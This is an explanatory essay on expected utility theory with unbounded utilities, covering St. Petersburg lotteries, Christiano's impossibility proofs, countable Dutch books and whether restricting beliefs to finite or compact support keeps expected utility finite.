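# Restricting beliefs to save unbounded utility: finite support, compact support and Gaussian tails

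## Utility, belief and the meaning of support

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and the rational choice is the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. This rule can fail for agents whose utility has no limit, such as someone who thinks that each further happy life adds the same amount of value, however many there already are. For such an agent, some probability distributions have an infinite average utility, or no average at all.

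One remedy is to limit utility. Another is to leave utility alone and restrict beliefs, so that a rational agent may hold only probability distributions that give a finite average utility. The two simplest such restrictions are finite support, which permits only finitely many outcomes, and compact support, which on a number line permits any spread of outcomes between two finite limits. The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, satisfies neither. People often use it to describe uncertain quantities, which is at least a reason to examine both restrictions carefully.

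### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is a complete way things might turn out. A utility function u assigns a real number to each outcome. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, a farmer's beliefs about next year's harvest form a lottery. A limit on which lotteries are permissible is therefore a limit on what an agent may believe.

Suppose that lottery L gives utility 10 or utility 0 with equal probability, so its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Lottery M gives utility 8 for certain. A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. An agent who rolls a four-sided die and plays L on a 1 and M on anything else faces a mixture with weight ¼ on L and ¾ on M. The mixture gives utility 10 with probability ⅛, utility 0 with probability ⅛ and utility 8 with probability ¾, so its expected utility is 7.25. The weighted average of the two lotteries'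 expected utilities is the same, ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 8 = 7.25.

Unlike the finite mixture above, a countable mixture has an infinite sequence of lotteries as its prizes, with weights such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on that add up to 1. Nearly all the problems with unbounded utility arise in countable mixtures.

Utilities are derived from preferences through a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, states it for an agent whose ranking of all lotteries with finitely many outcomes is complete and has no cycles. The theorem involves two further conditions. Independence requires that an agent who prefers P to Q also prefers P mixed with any third lottery to Q mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. Mixture continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probability shifts gradually from one lottery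 to another. A ranking satisfies both conditions if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale.

Whether an agent's utility function is bounded depends on the agent's preferences, not on the choice of scale. Assign utility 0 to one outcome and utility 1 to a better one. A third outcome has utility 1,000 precisely when the agent is indifferent between getting the utility-1 outcome for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the third outcome, with the utility-0 outcome otherwise. If utility is unbounded above, then for every positive probability, however small, there is some outcome good enough that the agent would give up the sure thing for that probability of getting it. Utility can also be unbounded below, when outcomes get bad without limit, or in both directions.

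### Finite support and compact support

The support of a lottery is the smallest closed set of outcomes that has probability 1. A set is closed if no sequence inside it converges to a point outside it. Equivalently, an outcome belongs to the support exactly when every open region around it has positive probability. Hosoya calls a lottery simple, the usual term in economics, if its support is finite, and compact-support if its support is compact. The expected utility of a simple lottery is always finite because it is a sum of finitely many finite terms, each a probability times a utility.

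Compactness generalises finiteness. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, some finite number of them also cover it. On the real line, a set is compact exactly when it is closed and lies between two finite limits. Every finite set is compact, so every lottery with finite support also has compact support.

| Distribution | Support | Finite? | Compact? |
|---|---|---|---|
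| Roll of a die | The numbers 1 to 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform distribution on [0,1] | All numbers from 0 to 1, ends included | No | Yes |
| Tosses of a fair coin up to the first head | All positive whole numbers | No | No |
| Gaussian | The whole real line | No | No |

The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 shows why the definition of support has to use regions rather than single points. Each number between 0 and 1 has probability zero, but it belongs to the support because any interval around it has positive probability.

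Neither the coin nor the Gaussian has finite or compact support, because both leave some positive probability beyond every finite limit. The chance that a fair coin needs more than 30 tosses to produce a head is below one in a billion, and the chance that a Gaussian quantity lands more than ten standard deviations above its mean is below 10⁻²³. These outcomes still count, because support depends only on where probability is positive, however small it is.

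Whether a lottery has compact support also depends on which quantity it is over. Suppose the coin pays ½ if the first head comes on toss 1, ¾ if it comes on toss 2, ⅞ on toss 3 and so on. The number of tosses has no upper limit, so its support is not compact. The payment, however, never reaches 1. Its support consists of those infinitely many fractions and their limit point 1, which has probability zero, and this set is compact.

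### The St. Petersburg construction

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a puzzle about the same coin, now known as the St. Petersburg paradox. The player wins 2ⁿ units of money if the first head comes on toss n, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each possible n adds 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. Yet most people would sell the right to play for a modest price.

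His cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of money grows only with its logarithm. In the version of the game in the lecture notes *decisions under risk*, a prize of 2ⁿ euros then has utility n × ln 2, and the expected utility is ln 4, or about 1.4. This equals the utility of 4 euros for certain, which is a believable price for the game.

Logarithmic utility solves the problem for this game but not for every game. The logarithm rises slowly but has no upper limit, so the problem returns if the prize for a first head on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ euros. For toss 5, the prize is about 79 trillion euros, and its logarithm is 2⁵. Each possible outcome again contributes 1 to expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

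The same recipe defeats every utility function that is unbounded above:

1. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, pick an outcome xₙ with u(xₙ) greater than 2ⁿ. There always is one, because u exceeds every finite limit.
2. Give xₙ the probability 2⁻ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1, so this is a lottery.
3. Each outcome contributes more than 1 to expected utility. The first N outcomes contribute more than N, and the total grows past every finite number.

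This argument does not depend on money or on the shape of the utility function. If utility is unbounded below, outcomes with utility below −2ⁿ give an expected utility of minus infinity by the same steps. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the agent can face an even chance of the good lottery and the bad one, whose expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Expected utility can also depend on the order in which outcomes are summed. In the lottery philosophers call the Pasadena game, the nth outcome has probability 2⁻ⁿ and a utility of magnitude 2ⁿ/n, positive for odd n and negative for even n. The contributions to expected utility are 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which in this order add up to ln 2, about 0.69. If each positive term is instead followed by two negative ones, the same contributions add up to half as much. Outcomes have no privileged order, so there is no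 reason to treat either sum as the value of the lottery. Mathematicians therefore call a utility function integrable under a lottery only when the expected *absolute value* of utility is finite, which ensures that expected utility is the same number in any order of summation. The utility function in the Pasadena game is not integrable, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit.

### Limiting utility or limiting belief

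A utility function u is safe whatever the agent believes exactly when it is bounded and measurable. Measurability is a technical condition that ensures events such as "utility exceeds 5" have a probability. If the absolute value of u never exceeds some number B, its expectation cannot exceed B under any lottery. If u is unbounded, applying the three steps of the construction to its absolute value produces a lottery under which u is not integrable.

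An agent who wants every permissible belief to yield a definite expected utility must therefore limit one of two things. With all lotteries allowed, utility has to be bounded. With an unbounded utility function, some lotteries have to go. (It is possible to refuse both limits and compare the troublesome lotteries by some rule other than expected utility, but that gives up the aim of a definite number for each.)

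Unbounded utility causes problems only when paired with certain beliefs. Logarithmic utility is unbounded, yet it gave a sensible price for Bernoulli's original game, which has infinite support. An agent whose utility equals some quantity, and whose beliefs about that quantity are Gaussian, has expected utility equal to the mean of that Gaussian. Suppose again that n is the number of tosses up to and including the first head. Expected utility is 2 if utility is n, 19 if utility is 1.9ⁿ, and infinite if utility is 2ⁿ. All three functions are unbounded and the belief is the same, but only the first two grow more slowly than the probabilities shrink.

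The example also suggests that an agent has to give up less belief than one might fear. If u is integrable under two lotteries, it is integrable under every mixture of them, because the expected absolute value of u under the mixture is a weighted average of two finite numbers. The lotteries that are safe for a given u are therefore closed under finite mixtures, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which mix only two lotteries at a time, make sense on them. But u may not be integrable under a countable mixture of safe lotteries. The St. Petersburg lottery, for example, is a countable mixture of sure outcomes that each have finite utility. An agent who keeps unbounded utility therefore has to forbid some countable mixtures, but not all of them.

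### Where the question comes from

Economists and statisticians faced this choice early, when deciding which lotteries a theory of preference should cover. The original theorem covers only simple lotteries and allows utility to be unbounded. In their 1954 textbook on games and statistical decisions, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick admitted every lottery over a countable list of outcomes, which requires utility to be bounded. The distinction had become textbook material by the time of Fishburn (1970), whose *Utility Theory for Decision Making* treats expected utility for simple probability measures in one chapter and connects the preference axioms with bounded utilities in a later chapter on general probability measures. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explained to a wider readership that an agent who maximises expected utility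 over infinite lotteries as well as finite ones must have a bounded utility function.

David Kreps, in his *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988), found both options disappointing. Simple lotteries exclude the Gaussian and uniform distributions, and bounded utility excludes the functions that economists routinely use. Hosoya mentions the square root and the logarithm of wealth, and a standard family that includes the logarithm, u(x) = (x^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where x is a positive amount and θ measures aversion to risk. Every member of this family is unbounded. For θ below 1, utility rises without limit as x grows. For θ above 1, it falls without limit as x approaches zero. For θ = 1, where the formula is replaced by its limit, the logarithm, it does both.

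There are options besides these two, as was also known before Kreps wrote. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave axioms for preferences over a set of lotteries closed under finite mixtures. They guarantee a utility function with a finite expectation under every lottery in the set, even when some of the lotteries are not simple and utility is unbounded. The axioms do not determine which lotteries a reasonable person ought to put in the set.

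That question came up again in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, under a post by the researcher Paul Christiano, who had proved that plausible rules of preference contradict one another if utility is unbounded and every lottery is allowed. Several commenters replied that the problem was integrability. One pointed out that only bounded functions are integrable under every probability distribution, so a defender of unbounded utility must accept some constraint on belief, such as finite support. Finite support seemed a very harsh constraint, so a commenter proposed a compromise in which beliefs have compact support and utility is continuous, meaning that it makes no sudden jumps between neighbouring outcomes. The commenter also asked for other pairs of conditions that would keep expected utility finite, preferably a pair that allows Gaussian beliefs. Economists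 meet that request by limiting how fast utility may grow.

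## The contradictions that restricted beliefs are meant to prevent

An infinite expected utility is not itself a contradiction. An agent could rank St. Petersburg lotteries by some rule other than expected utility, provided the resulting preferences made sense. Christiano's proofs rule out most such rules. The proofs derive a contradiction from conditions on preferences between lotteries that individually seem harmless, without assuming a utility function or computing expected values.

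### A lottery that is better than itself

Write A < B for "B is better than A", and treat an outcome as the lottery that gives it for certain. Christiano's first proof has three conditions:

1. Antisymmetry: no two lotteries are each better than the other. In particular, no lottery is better than itself.
2. Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … in which each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before. This means that an even chance of the next outcome, with X₀ otherwise, is better than the current outcome for certain. So X₁ < ½X₀ + ½X₂, X₂ < ½X₀ + ½X₄, and so on. The sequence starts with X₀ < ½X₀ + ½X₁.
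3. Dominance: if two countable mixtures have the same weights, and each prize in one is better than the matching prize in the other, then the mixture with the better prizes is better.

The ranking need not be complete, or even transitive. Now consider the lottery

L∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Unbounded utilities supplies a better replacement for every prize in it:

| Weight | Prize in L∞ | Better prize |
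|---|---|---|
| ½ | X₀ | ½X₀ + ½X₁ |
| ¼ | X₁ | ½X₀ + ½X₂ |
| ⅛ | X₂ | ½X₀ + ½X₄ |
| 1/16 | X₄ | ½X₀ + ½X₈ |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, the mixture of the better prizes is better than L∞. But the mixture gives each prize the same probability as L∞ does. Every row gives half its weight to X₀, for a total of ½. X₁ gets half of ½, which is ¼, X₂ gets ⅛, X₄ gets 1/16, and so on. So L∞ is better than itself, and antisymmetry fails.

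The proof does not depend on the factor of two. Christiano notes that a sequence in which each outcome is 0.00001% better than the last leads to the same result with a different mixture, which makes the proof similar to an earlier argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

This does not happen if the lottery has finitely many terms. Let L₄ be the lottery that keeps the first four terms of L∞ and gives the leftover probability of 1/16 to X₀. If we make the four replacements in the table and leave the leftover share alone, X₁, X₂ and X₄ keep their probabilities, but X₈ now has probability 1/32, taken from X₀'s share. The result is L₅, the lottery that keeps the first five terms.

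For example, utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 for X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄ and X₈ satisfy the condition. The expected utility of L₄ is then ¼ + ⅜ + 9/16, or about 1.19, and that of L₅ is about 2.03, so the replacement produces a different and better lottery. Repeating the step gives L₆, L₇ and so on, each longer and better than the last. Only L∞, which has no last term, is identical to the lottery that is meant to improve on it.

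An agent might try to avoid the contradictions by refusing to compare lotteries of infinite value. That means giving up dominance, which Christiano considers a serious loss. Once expected utility is infinite, such an agent has no preference for an extra dollar in every possible case, or for doubling the probability of every good outcome. Anyone who thinks utility is unbounded should also presumably give some small probability to facing a St. Petersburg lottery one day, whatever they do now. Every option then has infinite expected utility, so an agent that refuses to compare infinite lotteries can't compare any of its options.

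### A lottery both better and worse than the same outcome

Matters get worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Take a sequence X₁, X₋₂, X₄, X₋₈, … that alternates between good and bad outcomes, each more than twice as far from X₀ as the one before. Form the lottery

M∞ = ½X₁ + ¼X₋₂ + ⅛X₄ + 1/16 X₋₈ + 1/32 X₁₆ + …

Here Christiano uses a weaker form of dominance, which compares a mixture only with a single outcome X. The mixture is better than X if every prize in it is better than X, and worse if every prize is worse.

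We can pair the terms of M∞ from the beginning, X₁ with X₋₂, X₄ with X₋₈, and so on. In each pair the good outcome is twice as likely as the bad one, but the bad one is more than twice as far from X₀. Each pair is therefore a lottery worse than X₀, which makes M∞ worse than X₀. We can also leave X₁ by itself and pair X₋₂ with X₄, X₋₈ with X₁₆, and so on. Now the bad outcome in each pair is twice as likely as the good one, but the good one is more than twice as far from X₀. X₁ and every pair are better than X₀, so M∞ is better than X₀.

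The Pasadena game had a similar defect, since its total depended on the order of the terms. In M∞ the order stays fixed, and moving the brackets is enough to change the conclusion. An agent could avoid the contradiction only by accepting that a mixture of lotteries can fail to be better than X₀ even when every lottery in it is better than X₀. Christiano found it hard to think of a more basic principle to violate.

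In a follow-up post he reached both conclusions from weaker conditions. For outcomes that are unbounded only upward, he no longer assumes that better prizes make a strictly better mixture, but only that prizes at least as good make a mixture at least as good. This assumption alone does not produce a contradiction, because an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries of infinite expected utility satisfies it. He therefore adds transitivity and intermediate mixtures, the condition that if B is better than A, any proper mixture of the two is better than A and worse than B.

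The lottery in this version is K = ⅓X₀ + 2/9 X₁ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₄ + …, whose probabilities shrink by only a third at each step. Replacing prizes in K with ones that are no better produces a lottery K′, so K is at least as good as K′. But K is also the mixture ¼X₀ + ¾K′, and K′ is better than X₀. The principle of intermediate mixtures says that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery ranks strictly between them, so K must also be worse than K′, which is a contradiction.

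For outcomes unbounded in both directions, the follow-up derives a contradiction from only transitivity and a mild form of dominance, which says that a mixture of lotteries each at least as good as X is itself at least as good as X, and likewise for "at most as good". Its sequence fits utilities of 1, −2, 7, −14, 31 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Pairing the outcomes from the first term gives every pair an expected utility of 0, while pairing them from the second term gives every pair an expected utility of 1, the same as the utility of the unpaired first outcome. The lottery is therefore no better than an outcome of utility 0 and no worse than an outcome of utility 1, so by transitivity the worse outcome would have to be at least as good as the better one.

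Christiano advised people committed to unbounded utilities to stop representing uncertainty by probability distributions. Restricting which distributions are allowed is a much smaller change, if it works.

### Two tickets and a wasted journey

A preference for St. Petersburg lotteries also leads to bad choices over time. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine an agent called Lin who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket, A, for the original St. Petersburg game, with prizes in dollars. If the game stopped after n tosses, the ticket would be worth n dollars to her, so the full ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay only a finite sum. Any finite price for the ticket is therefore too low, but anything worth more than every finite sum is too high a price, because keeping it would certainly beat whatever the ticket paid, so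 adding infinite or otherwise exotic numbers to the utility scale does not help.

A stranger across town offers Lin $100 and ticket B in exchange for ticket A. Ticket B is for a separate game with the same rules. The tickets are equivalent and the ride costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has already paid out $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses to trade it for $116 and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever B had paid, because every possible payout is finite. Lin could have foreseen this, and she would certainly have been better off staying at home.

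If each game stopped after thirty tosses, the tickets would be worth $30 each. The stranger's $100 would then make the exchange attractive whatever B had paid, and the journey would have been a good idea.

Lin violates an infinite version of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made central to decision theory in 1954. According to Savage's principle, if the possibilities are divided into finitely many cases that each have positive probability, and B is at least as good as A in every case and better in at least one, then B is better overall. Russell and Isaacs extend this to a countable infinity of cases and call the result the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Lin prefers B to A given any particular result of A, and prefers A to B given any particular result of B. Under the extended principle, she would therefore have to prefer each ticket to the other.

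The same trouble arises for any lottery that is better than every outcome it can have. The lottery is a countable mixture of those outcomes, and also of copies of itself with the same weights. Each copy is better than the matching outcome, so the principle implies that the lottery is better than itself. Russell and Isaacs still allow utilities that are not bounded real numbers. For example, an agent may value a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park. But their principle rules out any endless series of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last relative to a fixed baseline. It therefore rules out unbounded real-valued utility if every countable lottery is available.

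### Gambles with the same distribution

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane found in 2009 that unbounded utility conflicts with the assumption, as Russell and Isaacs explain it, that preferences depend only on how probable each outcome is. This assumption is so common that it often goes unstated. It implies that two gambles are equally good if they give each outcome the same probability, even if they produce those outcomes in different circumstances.

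Let Z be the payoff, in units of utility, of a St. Petersburg game that pays 2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. Two other gambles, X and Y, depend on one more fair coin. X pays 2 if this coin lands heads and 2Z if it lands tails, and Y does the reverse. Each pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, which is the distribution of Z. All three should therefore be equally good, and trading a Z for an X or a Y should be worth nothing. But X and Y together pay 2Z + 2 however the coins land, so an agent who trades two copies of Z for one X and one Y gains 2 for certain from two trades that are each worth nothing.

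The construction needs a gamble with infinite expected value. If Z had a finite expectation m, and X and Y had the same distribution as Z, then X + Y would have expectation 2m and could not be certain to pay 2 more than 2Z. Part of the 2009 result concerns gambles with finite expectations, but only where the agent values a gamble above its expectation, which Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent betting allows for unbounded payoffs. That part creates no problem for an agent who values integrable lotteries at their expected utility.

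### An infinite series of favourable bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Vann McGee published one in 1999 against every agent whose utility is unbounded and who divides belief among infinitely many possibilities. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives a version with exact numbers. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the stakes are in units of utility:

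| | Tails on toss 1 (probability ½) | On toss 2 (¼) | On toss 3 (⅛) | On toss 4 (1/16) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 1 |
| All bets, continued for ever | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected gain of 1, so the agent accepts it. But the agent loses its winnings from each bet on the next one, and the initial loss of 1 remains.

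After n bets, there is a probability of 2⁻ⁿ that the first tail comes on toss n and the agent wins (n + 1)2ⁿ − 1. Otherwise the agent loses 1. After ten bets, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 11,263, and the expected gain is 10. As more bets are added, the prize grows and the chance of winning it shrinks, while the possible loss stays at 1. With the infinite collection, the agent still loses 1, but there is no toss on which the prize could come.

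Lopez-Wild shows that the guaranteed loss arises because the agent's total winnings or losses are unbounded, not because there are infinitely many bets. If the total never exceeds some fixed limit, however many bets have been made, then the expected gain of the whole infinite collection is the limit of the expected gains of its finite parts. No such collection can guarantee a loss to an agent whose probabilities obey the standard axioms. McGee's stakes grow without limit, so the finite parts can have expected gains of 1, 2, 3, … while the whole has an expected gain of −1.

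Several writers have denied that McGee's Dutch book shows that anyone is irrational. Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, points out that an agent can accept any finite number of the bets and do well. There is no best number to accept, just as there is no largest integer. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, compare the case to an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, she does better to take the next one too, but if she reasons this way about every piece, she is expelled. They conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require an agent to take every option that is better when considered by itself.

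Eve's story needs no unbounded utility, since the apple is finite and Eden is one fixed good. This counts against reading McGee's book as an argument specifically about the size of utilities. In McGee's game and in Eve's, every finite plan has a better one, so an agent cannot avoid choosing a plan that is worse than another. Lin's journey is harder to dismiss because she had only a handful of plans, and Russell and Isaacs stress that the one she should have followed, staying at home, was no worse than any of the others.

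McGee's book also calls for a different defence from the other contradictions. Each bet is integrable, and so is the whole collection, which amounts to a certain loss of 1. A rule that forbids non-integrable lotteries therefore does not by itself stop the agent from accepting one bet after another. An agent with a limited belief about how much there is to win can stop, however. A commenter on the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* supposes that each planet is worth 1 unit of utility and that the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Utility is unbounded, but its expectation is only 2. If the casino pays in planets, bet 3 requires at least 32 of them, and the probability that so many exist is 2⁻³¹, about one in two billion. The agent declines the bet because it would have a one-in-four chance of owing 12 planets in return for a practically worthless promise.

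### Finite and countable mixtures

All of these arguments use an infinite collection of lotteries or bets that contribute amounts whose sizes add up to infinity. Christiano's L∞ and M∞ and each of Lin's tickets are countable mixtures of this kind. Excluding such mixtures does not require finite support.

Suppose the agent permits exactly those lotteries under which the utility function is integrable, and ranks them by expected utility. This set is closed under finite mixtures and under learning. If the agent learns that an event of positive probability q has happened, the expected absolute value of utility rises to at most 1/q times its previous value, so it stays finite. The set includes the belief about planets, which has infinite support.

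The agent can keep dominance. Suppose two permitted countable mixtures have the same weights, and each prize in one has higher expected utility than the matching prize in the other. The expected utility of each mixture is the weighted sum of its prizes' expected utilities, and this sum is the same in any order and under any grouping. The first mixture's sum is larger term by term, so its total is larger. Dominance therefore holds for every pair of permitted mixtures it applies to, and the Countable Sure Thing Principle holds by the same reasoning. Christiano's proof fails at the outset because L∞ has infinite expected utility and is not in the permitted set.

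Russell and Isaacs argue against treating infinite cases as special, because the number of cases plays no part in the best arguments for the finite sure-thing principle. One argument is that an agent should not end up with an inferior plan merely because of gaining information. Another imagines a friend who shares the agent's beliefs and values and has learned something more, but may only give advice. The agent should surely follow that advice, yet Lin, before setting out, would rather commit herself to the exchange than be guided by a friend who knows how B turned out. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also common. For example, before looking out of the window, nobody has a finite list of everything that might be outside.

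They concede that some other arguments for the finite principle, such as those about the long run and those about collections of bets offered all at once, do not carry over as easily. They are also drawn to the opposite view, and are troubled by an example from Arntzenius and colleagues. Methuselah says that for any probability, however small, he would prefer that chance of some large enough number of extra years of life to a guaranteed dollar. His preferences seem entirely reasonable, but they commit him to valuing some lottery over lifespans more than any lifespan it could give him.

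This reply is strong against an agent who accepts St. Petersburg lotteries and drops the countable principle when it becomes inconvenient. One commenter on Christiano's follow-up proposed something similar, limiting the sure-thing principle to gambles that are not worth more than all their possible results. Such an agent must explain why Lin's journey is acceptable when a similar mistake with three possible results would not be. But the reply does not work against an agent who refuses to hold beliefs that involve such lotteries. Russell and Isaacs assume that the agent has preferences over every lottery on countably many outcomes. An agent who permits only integrable lotteries satisfies their principle and still has unbounded utility.

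Such an agent still faces a version of the same challenge, directed at its beliefs. Finite mixtures are permitted because a person can be unsure which of several lotteries they face, but a person can just as well be unsure between infinitely many. The answer has to be that even a countably infinite mixture is permitted if its weights shrink fast enough compared with the utilities at stake. That is a condition on what the agent believes, and it can be demanding. It can't require the agent to doubt that a fair coin has probability 2⁻ⁿ of first landing heads on toss n, so the agent has to doubt, more and more strongly as n grows, that a prize worth 2ⁿ would follow.

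Christiano thought that ordinary beliefs already fail this test. He tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress, with utility proportional to population, and could get no coherent answer. He judged that, given his own uncertainty about how many happy people there might be, the expected number diverges, as the expected payoff of a St. Petersburg lottery does. If the evidence supports such uncertainty, an agent who permits only integrable lotteries has to give up beliefs that seemed reasonable, and their inconvenience for decision theory is not enough to justify that.

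## Finite support: what it permits and what it rules out

An agent who keeps unbounded utility has to give up some beliefs, and requiring finite support is the crudest way to choose which. It permits only simple lotteries, whose expected utility is finite whatever the agent's utility function, so it excludes Christiano's L∞ and M∞. It also excludes many lotteries that cause no trouble, such as the number of times a fair coin must be tossed to get a head.

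### How finite lists determine utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for simple lotteries puts no limit on the utility function, and the way preferences determine that function shows why.

Once two outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, an outcome better than both has utility 1/p if a chance p of it is exactly as good as the utility-1 outcome for certain, as with the earlier outcome worth 1,000. Hosoya treats every other outcome x in a similar way:

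- If x ranks between the two, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble with chance p of the better outcome and the worse one otherwise. The utility of x is p.

- If x is worse than both, find the p at which the agent is indifferent between the utility-0 outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of x and the utility-1 outcome otherwise. The utility of x is −(1 − p)/p.

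Mixture continuity guarantees that such a p exists. No gamble here has more than two outcomes, so simple lotteries are enough to fix the utility of every outcome there is. This helps with a worry that Christiano raises in a footnote to his post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. If each decision involves only finitely many outcomes, he asks, in what sense do all the others exist? They exist as things the agent can compare. Each simple lottery has a best outcome, but no single limit covers the best outcomes of all of them. (The same footnote contains an objection about earlier decisions that shape later ones, which is harder to answer.)

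Independence then extends the ranking to longer lists of outcomes. Suppose a lottery gives utility 10 with probability ¼, utility 4 with probability ½ and utility 0 with probability ¼. The agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst. Independence lets us replace the middle outcome with that gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The result is a 0.45 chance of the best outcome and a 0.55 chance of the worst, which has an expected utility of 4.5, the same as the original lottery. A list of a thousand outcomes needs at most 998 such replacements. With an infinite list, the replacements never finish, and there may be no best or worst outcome to use in the gambles.

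The theorem uses no notion of which outcomes are close to one another, so utility can also be discontinuous. An agent might value any whole number n of litres of water at 2ⁿ and every other quantity at 0. This function is both unbounded and discontinuous, but the agent can still rank every simple lottery over quantities of water by expected utility.

The same axioms are too weak to determine how an agent ranks infinite lotteries. Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, point out that on a larger set of lotteries the axioms still give each lottery a value, but this value must equal expected utility only for simple lotteries and is, in principle, free for the rest. For example, if utility equals the prize, an agent could value the original St. Petersburg game at 7 and still satisfy independence and mixture continuity, given suitable values for the other lotteries.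 But the agent must value the game at 10 if it is cut off after ten tosses, with nothing paid if no head has appeared. The agent therefore prefers the shortened game, even though the full game never pays less and sometimes pays more.

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, notes that ordinary independence does not itself conflict with unbounded utility, even when every countable lottery is allowed. Only the version that covers countable mixtures conflicts with it, much like the Countable Sure Thing Principle. That version is harmless if the agent permits only simple lotteries, but it still applies in some cases, because a countable mixture can have finite support. For example, a coin game that pays one prize if the first head comes on an odd toss and another if it comes on an even toss has infinitely many cases but only two outcomes.

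### Why allowing every utility function requires finite support

The St. Petersburg construction started from an unbounded utility function and built a belief under which expected utility is infinite. The construction can also start from a belief and build a utility function.

Suppose a belief gives positive probability to each of infinitely many mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, A₃, …. Let utility be 1/P(Aₙ) for every outcome in Aₙ, and 0 for all other outcomes. Each event contributes P(Aₙ) × 1/P(Aₙ) = 1 to expected utility, so expected utility is infinite. The utility function is measurable because it is constant on each event.

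Such a sequence of events exists for every belief with infinite support. On the real line, any infinite support contains a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing sequence of points. We can put an interval around each point, short enough that no two intervals overlap. Each interval has positive probability by the definition of support, so the intervals can serve as the events.

For a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on have utilities of about 3, 7, 47, 759 and 32,000, and the utilities keep rising ever faster. For the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the upper half, the quarter below it, the eighth below that and so on have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which rise without limit as the quantity approaches 0. A belief confined to a short interval is therefore no safer than a Gaussian if utility may take any shape.

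Finite support turns every expectation into a finite sum. A belief is safe for every measurable utility function if and only if its support is finite, so no weaker restriction on beliefs is enough to allow all such functions.

One reason to insist on complete freedom in the choice of utility function is that it keeps belief and desire separate. If an agent permits only lotteries under which its own utility function is integrable, a change in what it cares about can make a belief impermissible with no change in the evidence. Two people with the same evidence but different values may have to believe different things. Finite support permits the same beliefs for everyone, whatever their utility functions.

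But an agent usually has to protect only one utility function, which requires much less than finite support. A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* proposed a set of lotteries closed under finite mixtures, which several readers took to mean finite support. The commenter clarified that finite support would be sufficient, but the proposal was only that an agent may combine finitely many permitted lotteries, some of which may have infinitely many outcomes.

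### What a finite list leaves out

A fair coin may take any number of tosses to land heads. An agent restricted to finite support must be certain that it will land heads by some particular toss, say the thirtieth. If the first 29 tosses all land tails, the agent must be sure that the next will land heads, while still regarding the coin as fair. Finite support therefore violates regularity, the principle that no genuine possibility should get probability zero.

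Counts with no natural maximum cause the same difficulty. Statisticians often describe the number of calls to a switchboard in an hour by a Poisson distribution, which gives k calls the probability e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, where λ is the average number. If the average is 3, the chance of more than 20 calls is about 1 in 85 billion, but it is still positive, as is the chance of exceeding any other number.

Finite support removes only remote possibilities in these two examples, but it removes nearly every possible value of a continuous quantity. An agent who believes that a table is 1.50, 1.51 or 1.52 metres long gives probability zero to every length in between. Adding a thousand more lengths still leaves gaps between them. Finite support therefore rules out the uniform distribution as well as the Gaussian, even though the uniform distribution involves no extreme values.

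The agent could try to satisfy the finite-support requirement by describing outcomes less finely. Tomorrow's weather has two outcomes if the agent records only "rain" or "no rain", perhaps a hundred if it records rainfall to the nearest millimetre, and infinitely many if it records the exact depth. Whether the agent's belief about the weather has finite support then depends on how the agent describes the weather, which seems to have little to do with rationality.

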